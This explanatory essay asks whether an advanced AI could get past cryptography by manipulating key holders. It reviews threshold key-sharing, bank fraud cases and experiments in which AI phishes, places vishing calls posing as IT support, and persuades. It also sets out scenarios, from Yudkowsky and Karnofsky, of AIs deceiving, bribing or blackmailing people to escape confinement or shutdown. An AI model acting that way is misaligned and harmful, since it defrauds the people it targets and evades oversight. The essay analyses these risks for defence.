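# Could an advanced AI get past cryptography by manipulating the people who hold the keys?

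## Why an AI might attack key holders instead of ciphers

Banks, governments, messaging services and owners of digital currency depend on cryptography, the use of mathematics to keep information secret and prove who sent it. A well-designed cipher can withstand an attacker with enormous computing power, but people still have to run the system around it. They choose passwords, approve payments and help colleagues who have lost their phones. Security specialists call it social engineering when an attacker gets access by deceiving or pressuring one of these people instead of defeating a technical safeguard.

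Some writers on AI risk expect a superintelligence to excel at manipulating key holders. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far better than any human at nearly all mental tasks, including social ones. If these writers are right, strong encryption would do little to stop such a system, because it could manipulate people into giving up their keys. Critics reply that engineers can build systems in which no single person can give a key away. The dispute is about what an AI could do, which is a separate question from whether it would try.

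### What a key does, and how a person can undo it

A key is a secret number that lets its holder decrypt data or sign a message or payment. In the simplest kind of encryption, the sender and receiver share one key, and a cipher, which is a method for scrambling data, uses that key to both scramble and unscramble the message. Designers usually publish the method, so secrecy depends on the key. One version of AES, the most widely used cipher, has 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine testing a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all.

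Public-key cryptography uses a pair of numbers called keys. The holder publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. To sign a message, the holder's device computes a value from the message and the private key, which anyone can check with the public key. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed. A bitcoin payment is a signed message.

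A sound cipher prevents an attacker who lacks the key from reading or forging anything in a feasible amount of time. This guarantee does not cover what key holders do. A key holder is anyone who knows a key, controls a device that stores one, or can authorise its use. Such a person can undo the protection in four ways, even if the cipher remains unbroken.

- Disclose the key. A caller posing as a colleague asks for a password or recovery phrase, and the holder reads it out. The caller can then decrypt and sign exactly as the holder could.
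- Sign the wrong thing. The screen shows a routine transfer while the device receives a different one, or a plausible invoice carries a thief's account number. The signature is valid, because the right key made it.
- Approve a reset. Most services let people back in after they forget a password. A help-desk worker who believes a false story issues new credentials to a stranger, who never needs the old ones.
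- Install bad software. A program that the holder trusts can copy a key from memory, record it during typing, or alter what the screen shows.

A safeguard against one kind of manipulation often leaves others open. Some companies use a signing service, a system that stores keys and signs on request, so that no employee sees the key. Employees can't read the key out over the telephone, but they can still be persuaded to ask the service to sign a fraudulent payment. A hardware security key is a device that proves identity only to the genuine website and never reveals its secret to the user. It protects against fake login pages, but it doesn't stop a help desk from registering a replacement device for an attacker who asks convincingly.

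### Bypassed, not penetrated

Security engineers noticed long before the current debate about AI that attackers seldom try to break the cipher. Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of the RSA public-key system, made this point in his June 2003 lecture for the 2002 Turing Award. Kabay (2004), in *RSA founders give perspective on cryptography*, quotes him as saying, "Cryptography is typically bypassed, not penetrated." Shamir knew of no major security failure in which hackers had got in by heavy-duty codebreaking. He also cited figures from American police wiretaps. State and local investigators had met encryption in 16 of roughly 1,300 cases, and it did not stop them from gathering the evidence they needed in any of the 16. Shamir repeated the principle at an industry conference in April 2015 and was unsurprised that it still held, as Threatpost's *'Fully Secure Systems Don't Exist'* reported.

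A remark in a lecture is thin evidence, but *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) supplied case histories. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, was advising hundreds of British bank customers who were suing over withdrawals they said they had never made. For that work he interviewed former bank employees and criminals, analysed victims' statements and searched the literature on cash-machine fraud. Many banks at the time computed each customer's PIN by encrypting the account number with a single secret key, called the PIN key. Anyone who obtained that key could forge a card for any account.

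Most of the actual frauds came from mistakes in building and managing the systems, although the designers had prepared for expert codebreakers. Anderson listed many technical weaknesses in banks' encryption products, but only two had led to losses. People also handed over keys with hardly any prompting. Banks sent each cash machine its key in two printed halves, carried by two officials, so that neither would ever have both. Branch managers were happy to give the halves to the maintenance engineer, because they disliked standing around during the service and many of the older ones thought using a keyboard was beneath their dignity. At another bank, an engineer received both of the chips that stored the master keys. The bank had a two-person procedure, but the staff had changed since the chips were last used and nobody knew how to follow it.

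This evidence has two limits when applied to AI. First, insiders or carelessness caused much of the theft that Anderson described, and elaborate deception played a small part. The survey therefore shows that ciphers were not the weakest point, but not that attackers usually got in by persuasion. Second, thieves take the easiest route available, so the fact that human criminals of the early 1990s avoided codebreaking reflects how hard it was for them. An attacker that found the mathematics easy might choose differently.

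### The argument about superintelligence

Writers who worry about AI manipulation mostly discuss it in general terms and say little about encryption. The argument below combines points from their texts and applies them to keys.

1. Without the key, defeating a sound cipher is infeasible, even for a superintelligence.
2. For nearly every protected system, some person can disclose the key, use it, or authorise access.
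3. Deception, bribery, threats and persuasion work on people, at least some of the time.
4. A superintelligence would be better at all of these than any human.

It follows that a superintelligence seeking what the cipher protects would do better to work on the people.

The reasoning closest to this idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, who wrote much of the reference site Arbital. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* separates problems by whether extra intelligence helps. A problem is "rich" if more thinking keeps turning up better moves. Some hard problems are not rich, because an attempt that nearly succeeds gives no hint of how to improve it, and on these a far smarter agent may do no better than a human. Arbital does not name ciphers, but a good cipher is designed to be this kind of problem, since a guess that gets all but one bit of the key right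 yields the same useless noise as a guess that gets every bit wrong. The page gives human psychology as an example of a rich domain, and says that a realistic model of human minds could let an AI manipulate its operators and people in the outside world.

Arbital also notes that tic-tac-toe is not rich, unless the real contest is against a human player whom one might bribe or distract. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) explains that a perfect player limited to the game's moves can only draw against a person who knows the game, but a player that could reach the internet might pay a bystander to punch the opponent. Every game and every computer is part of a much more complicated world, where an agent that cannot win by the rules can look for another way to win. In *AI safety mindset*, Yudkowsky applies this to computer security, noting that professionals know the best way to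 get a password is often to "pretend to be the IT department and call someone up and ask them".

Other texts add that one weak person among many may be enough. Yudkowsky (2006), a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), sketches one way an AI confined to the internet might gain physical power. One step requires at least one person online whom the AI can bribe, blackmail or trick into doing some laboratory work. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a new superintelligence would probably need humans at first and, in The Spectator's summary, might have to manipulate people to get their help. The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*, lists the objection they are answering, which is how an AI stuck inside a computer could threaten anyone.

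Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists the manipulation of human psychology among the "cognitive superpowers" an advanced AI might have. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), cites this list but argues that the danger does not depend on it. Karnofsky assumes AIs with roughly human abilities and estimates that the computing power used to train the first of them could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Those copies could recruit human allies through manipulation, deception, blackmail or honest promises of better treatment later. In Karnofsky's scenario they do this to get property and servers safe from shutdown, but the same methods would work for getting keys. Premise 4 matters much less in this version, because an attacker with ordinary persuasive skill who can approach millions of people at once will find some who give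 in.

The best-known attempt to demonstrate such manipulation is a set of role-plays that Yudkowsky began in 2002. A person playing a confined AI talked at least two human gatekeepers into releasing it. The exercise proves little because the transcripts are secret.

Premise 4 is weaker than it looks, because an AI could be better than any human at persuasion and still fail to persuade a particular person. Arbital compares a superintelligence to a superhuman Go player who beats the world champion despite giving away a two-stone advantage, and suggests that an AI might similarly talk its way out of confinement. But in Go, a large enough handicap defeats any player. A key holder who ignores all incoming messages and acts only on requests confirmed in person puts a remote persuader at a very large handicap. Experiments measuring AI persuasion provide some evidence about how large the handicap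 would need to be.

The conclusion also compares only two routes, breaking ciphers and manipulating people. An AI could instead exploit software flaws. Karnofsky suspects that most systems contain such flaws and that finding them takes no exceptional skill. Anderson's survey included a bank whose cash machines, when someone inserted a telephone card, behaved as if the previous customer's card had been inserted again. Thieves watched customers type their PINs, then used telephone cards to withdraw money from their accounts. Even if people are easier to attack than ciphers, a capable AI might find buggy programs easier to attack than either.

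### AI has begun to find weaknesses in ciphers

Premise 1 has held up less well than the others in 2026. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), the AI company Anthropic described an attack on HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures meant to resist future quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review before Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a method that effectively halves its key strength. The search took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. Cryptographers usually count strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving 128 bits therefore cuts the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, which would take the imaginary machine about seven months instead of ten billion billion years.

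HAWK was not yet in use, but on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*). They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards for resisting quantum computers. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery as new and valid.

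None of this contradicts what cryptographers had promised, since they never had a proof that most ciphers were secure. RSA depends on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a large number. Yudkowsky points out that nobody has proved this is hard for ordinary computers, though there are good mathematical reasons to think so. Estimates of the difficulty have been wrong before. Kabay recalls that RSA's inventors offered $100 for factoring a 129-digit number and expected it to take 40 quadrillion years, but volunteers with thousands of networked computers did it in 1994. In lecture slides reproduced in Financial Cryptography (2004), Shamir predicted that AES would stay secure for the foreseeable future and that some public-key schemes would be broken within a few years.

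HAWK had hidden structure that a better searcher found, so the plain around the peak, in Arbital's terms, was not flat. People may therefore not always be the easier target. Unlike deception, a mathematical break can expose every key of the affected type, and it doesn't risk making an employee suspicious with a strange phone call. But defenders can replace a weak cipher, which they can't do with human psychology. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own move to the newer standards to the first half of 2027.

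### Dividing the key among several people

The main reply to the argument goes after premise 2. It grants that people are fallible and denies that any one of them needs the power to give access. In a threshold scheme, a set number of several key holders must act together before a key can be used. Shamir published the standard method in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). Suppose a company wants any three of five directors to be able to use a key. A computer draws a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, and gives each director one point on the curve. Three points determine a parabola, so any three directors can recover the height. Through two points, however, run parabolas that cross the axis at every possible height. Two directors who pool their points have learned nothing about the key. (The working version uses whole-number arithmetic that wraps around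 at a fixed limit, which makes the statement exact.)

If a key is split so that recovering it takes three points, no amount of intelligence can extract it from two, because they don't contain the information. This is a theorem, whereas the difficulty of factoring is unproven. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that even a superintelligence cannot do what is mathematically impossible, so people should run powerful AI only on hardware and software with machine-checkable proofs that they meet stated requirements. Under this approach, engineers would prove that a device holding a key never releases it and never signs without three approvals.

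Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs concern symbols. Applying a proof to the physical world requires an accurate model of that world, and no such model exists for the threats people fear most, including human behaviour. Thirty years earlier, Anderson had made a related complaint about government schemes for certifying security products, which assumed that the people installing and operating the products would make essentially no errors. Shamir's theorem remains true, but it guarantees only that two points are useless, not that a third director will refuse to hand over a point. It also doesn't help if the cipher itself fails, since an attacker who can compute the private key from the public one doesn't need the directors.

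When an attacker targets key holders, security depends on how often they are fooled and whether they are fooled independently. In a simple model, the attacker has the same chance *p* of fooling each holder, independently of the others. If any one of *n* holders can give access, the attacker succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the attacker must fool at least three of five holders, the probability is 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

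| Chance of fooling each holder | At least one of 20 | Three or more of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 88% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 99.9% | 16% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 70% | over 99.9% | 84% |

These rates are assumptions. Phishing experiments measure how many people click a link, and a click is not yet a stolen key. If an attacker has a 10% chance of success with each person, a company where any of 20 employees can grant access will probably be breached, while the three-of-five company is nearly safe. At 50%, the three-of-five scheme protects no better than a single key holder, and above 50% it protects less, because the attacker will usually get three shares. Requiring all five shares lowers the attacker's overall chance at the 70% rate to 17%, but losing one share then locks the owners out permanently.

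Repeated attempts also help the attacker. If each holder faces ten independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance of fooling a given holder rises to 65% and the chance of fooling three or more of the five rises to 77%. This assumes that nobody who sees through an attempt warns the others. If the first refusal raises an alarm that ends the attack, the attacker must fool the first three people in a row, and the chance of success falls to 0.1%. A threshold scheme therefore protects an organisation much better when its members report odd requests.

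The 0.9% figure depends mostly on the assumption that holders err separately, which is also the easiest assumption to break. If each holder's overall chance of erring stays at 10%, but half of it comes from a single deception that fools all five together, the chance of losing the key rises to about 5%. If the whole 10% comes from such a deception, five holders are no safer than one. An attacker can cause this kind of shared error by corrupting something all the holders rely on, such as the screen that shows them what they are signing, as thieves did to the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025.

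Anderson had found the same weakness in 1993. A bank's auditors and senior managers gathered to create an important key, but the bank had no terminal that worked with the equipment, so a contractor lent them a laptop. The laptop recorded everything that passed through it, and the contractor later used the recording to decrypt the bank's PIN key, apparently for fun. More witnesses in the room would not have prevented this.

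An attacker can also target the rule that requires several key holders. One bank in Anderson's survey had kept thefts low by requiring two people to handle unissued cards and PINs. To cut costs, a protégé of the deputy managing director then sent every branch a circular abolishing this requirement. Losses rose tenfold, and managers who knew better kept quiet to protect their careers. A single official had removed the need to fool two clerks at each branch. Anyone who can change the number of holders required is in effect a key holder too, and the scheme protects the key only if changing that number takes as many people as using the key.

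## Experiments in which AI tries to get people to click, disclose or comply

A threshold scheme's protection depends on how often an attacker can fool each key holder. The experiments below measure success at easier tasks, mostly phishing, which means sending deceptive messages to get people to open a link, reveal a password or install a program. Generic phishing sends the same message to many people, while spear phishing tailors the message to one recipient. Most researchers report a click rate, the share of recipients who open the link in a harmless test message.

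Tailoring a message to each target used to take a person's time, but a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can now do it for a few cents.

### Volunteers at universities

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built a tool that runs phishing campaigns without human involvement (*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, 2024). An AI agent searches the web for information about the target, usually reads two to five sources, and writes a profile. A language model uses the profile to write an email, and the tool sends it and records any click.

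The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, offering a $5 gift card or donation. Recruits gave their affiliation and field of work. The researchers told them to expect targeted marketing emails but did not mention phishing, then split them at random into four groups of about 25.

| Group | Email | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Ordinary spam, lightly edited | 12% |
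| Human experts | One email for the whole group | 54% |
| AI alone | A different email for each person | 54% |
| AI with human help | The same, but researchers could correct it | 56% |

The profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of targets and described the wrong person for 4%. The researchers also did the research and writing by hand for four targets, which took about 34 minutes per target. The tool cost about four cents per email.

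The equal scores are weak evidence that AI and human experts are equally good. In groups this small, a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate from roughly 35% to 72%. The human group's email invited people to join research projects, and the researchers had written it to suit almost anyone at a university. The AI therefore matched one good template, and the study didn't compare it with a person who had studied each target.

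A formatting error further complicates the comparison. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues report in the 2026 journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, that the link in 11 of the 24 expert emails accidentally extended over the rest of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13. The difference may be due to chance, but a small detail like this could easily have changed the result.

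The rates may not carry over to other people. These recruits expected tailored email, had told the sender their field, and received the kind of offers students look for. But only 60 of the 101 either claimed their reward within a week or clicked, so some of the rest may never have seen the message.

### Staff at a German university

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger test, on 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig. The researchers built the experiment into one of the university's regular phishing drills. Their program started with only email addresses, searched the web for each person, and passed the top five results to language models, which wrote a profile and then an email.

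About half the staff, 4,010 people, had some public information linked to their email address. Most of them got spear-phishing emails written by AI. A senior security researcher wrote individual emails to a random 100 of them, and another 600 got generic emails for comparison. The rest of the staff got generic emails written by either a person or AI.

| Email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
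| Generic, human | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Spear phishing, AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Spear phishing, human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The paper reports a rate of 10.0% for AI spear phishing, calculated from emails sent. The 10.4% here is calculated from emails delivered, as are the other rates.

In an experiment by Czybik and colleagues, AI-personalised emails had about 1.8 times the click rate of generic emails sent to people with public information about them. Those generic emails drew 32 clicks from 547 deliveries, or 5.9%. The paper's own figure of 2.74 overstates the effect of personalisation, because most of the generic emails went to people without public information, who clicked on them less often than other staff did. Personalisation cost about $0.03 per email, including the searches.

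The human writer did much better than the AI while spending only seven minutes on each target. Human experts also beat the AI in a 2023 experiment by Heiding's group with 112 participants. According to a summary by Czybik and colleagues, the experts reached click rates of up to 79% and GPT-4 up to 44%. Heiding and colleagues present their 2024 result as a significant improvement in AI, and judged that 71% of the AI's emails needed no changes, compared with 25% a year earlier. Yet the AI's click rate rose by only ten percentage points between the two experiments, while the human experts' rate fell by 25, so much of the narrowing of the gap came from the lower human rate. That fall may reflect different recipients and emails more than any change in skill.

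Several differences probably contributed to the gap between the AI's 54% with volunteers and its 10% in Braunschweig. The university's staff had received phishing training, and a week before the test emails began, a message told them to expect another drill. The volunteers had signed up for tailored email. Differences like these probably also lowered the human writers' score, which fell from 54% to 24% even though the Braunschweig writer tailored every message.

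The AI's score fell further, plausibly because the models were weaker. The Braunschweig researchers used small open models that ran on their own hardware, to meet privacy rules and imitate a secretive attacker. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much more capable commercial model, had written the emails to the volunteers.

The spam filter can't explain the gap, because the university set it to let the test emails through, which could only have raised the click rate. The filter would have made little difference anyway, since it flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it.

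The human writer's 24% came from one researcher working at seven minutes per email, which is not the limit of human skill, let alone that of a superintelligence. Czybik and colleagues treat that figure as an upper bound on what better models could achieve, but their experiment gives no reason to expect one there.

### When personal details help and when they backfire

In Braunschweig, AI spear phishing worked least well on the people who revealed the most about themselves online. The researchers divided recipients into three groups by profile length, and the click rates were 12.7% for the shortest profiles, 12.1% for the middle group and 6.3% for the longest.

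Among staff who got generic emails, the groups with the longest and shortest profiles clicked equally often, 10 times in 183 deliveries each. Those numbers are small, but they suggest that the weaker results for long profiles came from the emails rather than from more careful recipients. Czybik and colleagues compared the emails with the profiles and found that models given more material paraphrased more and drifted further from the facts. The emails based on long profiles therefore contained fewer details that the recipient would recognise.

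In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at which details persuade people. They asked 180 American workers for facts about their jobs and had GPT-4o use them to write phishing emails at four levels of detail. The lowest level used only the employer's name, and the highest added a coworker and a shared project. The share of workers who said they would open the link rose from 31.9% at the lowest level to 43.0% at the highest. The workers knew the emails were simulated phishing, so these figures reflect stated intentions rather than actual clicks.

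Details made workers suspicious when they were wrong or vague. One worker doubted a reference to lesson plans because the job didn't involve any. About a third of the comments on personal details cited them as a reason for doubt. Workers also noticed when a request came through an unlikely channel, such as an email about something their office would handle by telephone. An attacker who had already read a company's internal messages would make fewer of these mistakes.

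Greater detail also made people less likely to report the email. Among workers who would not open the link, the share who would report the email fell from 37% to 28%, while the share who would only delete it rose from 14% to 20%. Key holders who delete a forged email without reporting it protect themselves but don't warn the next holder.

### AI as a phishing filter

Defenders can use the same models to check incoming email for phishing. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate how suspicious 381 emails were. It flagged 97.25% of the 363 phishing emails, including all 51 that AI had written for the volunteers, and none of the 18 legitimate ones. The researchers estimate that screening 1,000 emails with newer models costs $3 to $9.

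Eighteen legitimate emails are too few to show how often the filter raises false alarms. A filter that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate mail would still have about a 5% chance of letting all 18 through. Suppose an office receives 10,000 emails, of which 1% are phishing, roughly the share that Heiding and colleagues cite. The filter catches 97 of the 100 phishing emails. If it also flags 1% of the legitimate ones, it raises 99 false alarms, so about half its warnings are wrong. If it flags 15%, it raises nearly 1,500 false alarms, and staff would probably start ignoring its warnings.

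Detection also depends heavily on the model. Claude flagged all 51 emails, while GPT-4o flagged only 15% of them. Attackers can also adapt. Czybik and colleagues describe earlier research in which one model drafted phishing emails and a second criticised them until they no longer looked suspicious.

### Telephone calls and a week of conversation

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes ViKing, a system that makes voice phishing ("vishing") calls. Software transcribes what the person says, a version of GPT-4 composes a reply, and a synthetic voice speaks it.

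The researchers could not ethically steal real secrets, so they recruited 240 people online to play the secretary of an invented company. Each participant had a set of invented facts, some public and some confidential, and took three calls. In one call, the caller tried to get the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's social security number, or the secretary's username and password.

The system obtained the information from 124 of the 240 participants, or 52%. Warnings reduced its success rate but did not stop it. Of the 60 participants told only to act professionally, 46 disclosed the information. Another 60 were told beforehand that the company had been targeted by such calls and that employees had to protect its information, and 20 of them still disclosed it. A successful attack cost between $0.50 and $1.16.

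The login is the closest thing to a key in any of these experiments. The AI caller posed as IT support, as in Yudkowsky's example, and 35 of the 80 people it asked gave their login. They included 14 of the 20 people with the least warning and 6 of the 20 with the most.

These people had nothing to lose by disclosing an invented password, and being helpful was part of their role. The experiment also had no human callers for comparison, so it does not show whether AI does this better than a person. Of the 116 people who disclosed nothing usable, 48 put the caller off, for example by offering to transfer the call or asking for an email. Insisting on another channel can protect a key holder who doesn't realise the caller is lying.

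Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting scams in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. In these scams, criminals befriend or court a stranger online for weeks, then steer the victim into a fake investment. The researchers had 22 people text with two partners for seven days, in conversations that stayed platonic. Participants believed both partners were human, but one was an AI agent instructed to deny being an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people) and the human persuaded 18% (about four). Participants also reported significantly more trust in the AI.

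This is the only one of these experiments in which AI outperformed people, and the human partners were modest competition. They had six hours of training and took part as one of their ordinary work duties. The AI also recommended a productivity app, which participants may have found more useful than the puzzle app the human partners recommended. The AI may also have done better because it kept the conversation going. Participants sent it 70% to 80% of their messages, and a real attacker could also use an AI to keep targets talking.

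Gressel and colleagues ran the conversations through content filters from Meta, Google and OpenAI, and none of the filters flagged a single conversation. Each message looked like ordinary friendly chat.

The researchers also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. But the gangs still gave the final step, getting the victim's money, to their most skilled human staff, and trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI for the long conversations.

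### From a click to a key

Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a click leads to a loss. They used marketing figures instead, which show that between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale, depending on the industry, with a median of 2.35%. At the median, a 54% click rate would mean a loss for about 1.3% of recipients, and a 10% click rate would mean a loss for about 0.2%. In the telephone experiment, 44% of the people asked for a login gave it. These figures are too far apart to provide a per-person rate for the threshold calculation.

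Low costs help an attacker most when fooling any one of thousands of people is enough. In the researchers' economic model, which includes the cost of building the tool, AI phishing breaks even at about 2,800 targets if 7.9% of clicks earn the attacker money, and at about 46,000 if only 0.6% do. An attacker after one very valuable key could already afford to pay a person for 34 minutes of research, or for months of it. For that attacker, AI matters mainly if it succeeds more often than a skilled human.

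The models in these experiments date from 2023 to early 2025, and current ones would probably write better messages and make fewer factual mistakes. None of the participants was a trained key holder. The volunteers risked little by opening a link about research work, and the secretaries had no real company to protect. Someone who guards a bank's signing key has more reason to be suspicious and usually has colleagues to consult, which should lower the attacker's chances. But an attacker seeking that key would prepare for much longer than a tool that sends one email or makes one call. No participant had a real key to give up, so these experiments don't show which effect is larger.

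## Experiments on how far AI can change people's minds

Someone can click a phishing link in a careless moment, but an attacker has to persuade a key holder who hesitates. Researchers have tested AI's ability to persuade people in much larger experiments than those on phishing. The results are good evidence on whether AI persuades better than people and whether larger models persuade better than small ones. They are weaker evidence on whether someone whose belief has changed will then break a duty, such as the duty to keep a key secret.

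### A quiz with money at stake

Earlier studies comparing AI and human persuaders had conflicting results, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the variation to context. Many of those studies also gave participants little reason to try hard. To address this, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid both the human persuaders and the people being persuaded.

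The study recruited 1,242 people online. Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions, including trivia and forecasts, and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also wrote the emails to the university volunteers. On each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and that its advice might not help.

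| Persuader argued for | Correct answers, working alone | With a human persuader | With Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| The wrong answer | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |

When Claude argued for a wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% for human persuaders. Deception caused only some of these errors, because people working alone got about 30% of the questions wrong. Judging by the drop in accuracy, Claude turned roughly one in five otherwise correct answers into wrong ones, and the human persuaders about one in nine.

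On the first question, quiz takers followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than a human's, but this lead shrank by about one point per question. Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. When quiz takers stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, their rate of following its advice fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Some of this drop might be explained by those quiz takers being stubborn, but the rate barely fell for human persuaders who failed in the same way. An AI that has to deceive the same key holder repeatedly may lose credibility faster than a person would.

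The human persuaders had a motive but no special skill, and they typed about 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues compared another model, DeepSeek v3, with the humans from the first experiment. The model was better than they were at arguing for wrong answers, but its overall advantage was not statistically significant.

### Debaters, canvassers and the volume of facts

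Newer models have since been tested against much stronger human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations held between October 2025 and May 2026. In most of them, a persuader argued for a position on British policy, and the listener rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after. The AI persuaders included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human persuaders included elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues themselves and were paid to prepare for about eight hours.

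| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was too small to rule out chance.

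When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its lead and did no better than the coached debaters. Debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken 95 seconds, while the AI had written 294 words in under a second. With these limits, the AI also made only about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved, and listeners mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

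If the AI is more persuasive because it says more, its lead should shrink on the telephone, where a person can talk as fast as an AI. An organisation could also reduce that lead by accepting requests for access only on a short form. Neither restriction would make the AI harmless, since the slowed version was still as persuasive as a coached debating champion.

The AI's effect had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9. This would hamper an attacker who needed an insider's lasting loyalty, but a thief needs to convince the key holder only once.

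### Why the scaling result is hard to extrapolate

Whether a stronger AI would be much more persuasive depends on what makes current ones persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest study of this question. It involved 76,977 British adults and 19 language models, and covered 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by about 9.4 points in a typical condition.

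| Change to the AI | Added shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| A later release of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 points |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness, open models | 2.3 points |
| The same method, commercial models | 0.6 points |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Personalisation | 0.4 points |

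The two GPT-4o releases differed in post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change the listener's mind most. At each turn, the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the second model rated highest. This made a small open model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

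Each additional factual claim was associated with a further shift in opinion of about 0.3 points. The density of claims accounted for 44% of the variation between conditions, and 75% among models that developers had post-trained themselves. Responses with more claims were often less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the later version of GPT-4o to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a by-product of making more claims.

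Personalisation mattered little here, although it had nearly doubled the click rate in Braunschweig. This is probably because mentioning a recipient's real project makes a forged email look genuine, whereas knowing someone's age and politics only helps a model choose among arguments.

At the estimated rate of 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, a millionfold increase would add less than ten points, which suggests that size alone would not make an AI irresistible. But extending the trend that far is unreliable, because the models behind it span less than a 100,000-fold range of computing power, which is itself a poor measure of ability. The two GPT-4o releases differed only in post-training, yet the gap between them was larger than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Among models post-trained by their developers, the estimated gain per tenfold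 increase ranged from −1.2 to 1.9 points, which is compatible with no gain. The gains must also shrink eventually, because agreement can't exceed 100.

The AI in these experiments also argued only about policy. It couldn't pose as a listener's manager, offer a bribe or make a threat, but a superintelligence seeking a key could try all three.

The 2025 models moved opinion by 10.6 points when told to use facts, and the AI in the 2026 experiments moved it by about 13 points using the same strategy. This modest rise is a rough check on the trend, because the two studies used different issues and control groups, and the later one still included GPT-4o.

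### From belief to action

A shift on an opinion scale may not lead to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI try to get people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Compared with a neutral chat, a persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the second experiment, arguing with facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures.

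The AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, but it got signatures mainly from those who did. This is partly reassuring, because a key holder with a duty to refuse resembles an opponent more than a supporter. But a help-desk worker already wants to help colleagues who have lost their phones, so an attacker only has to convince the worker that they are one of those colleagues.

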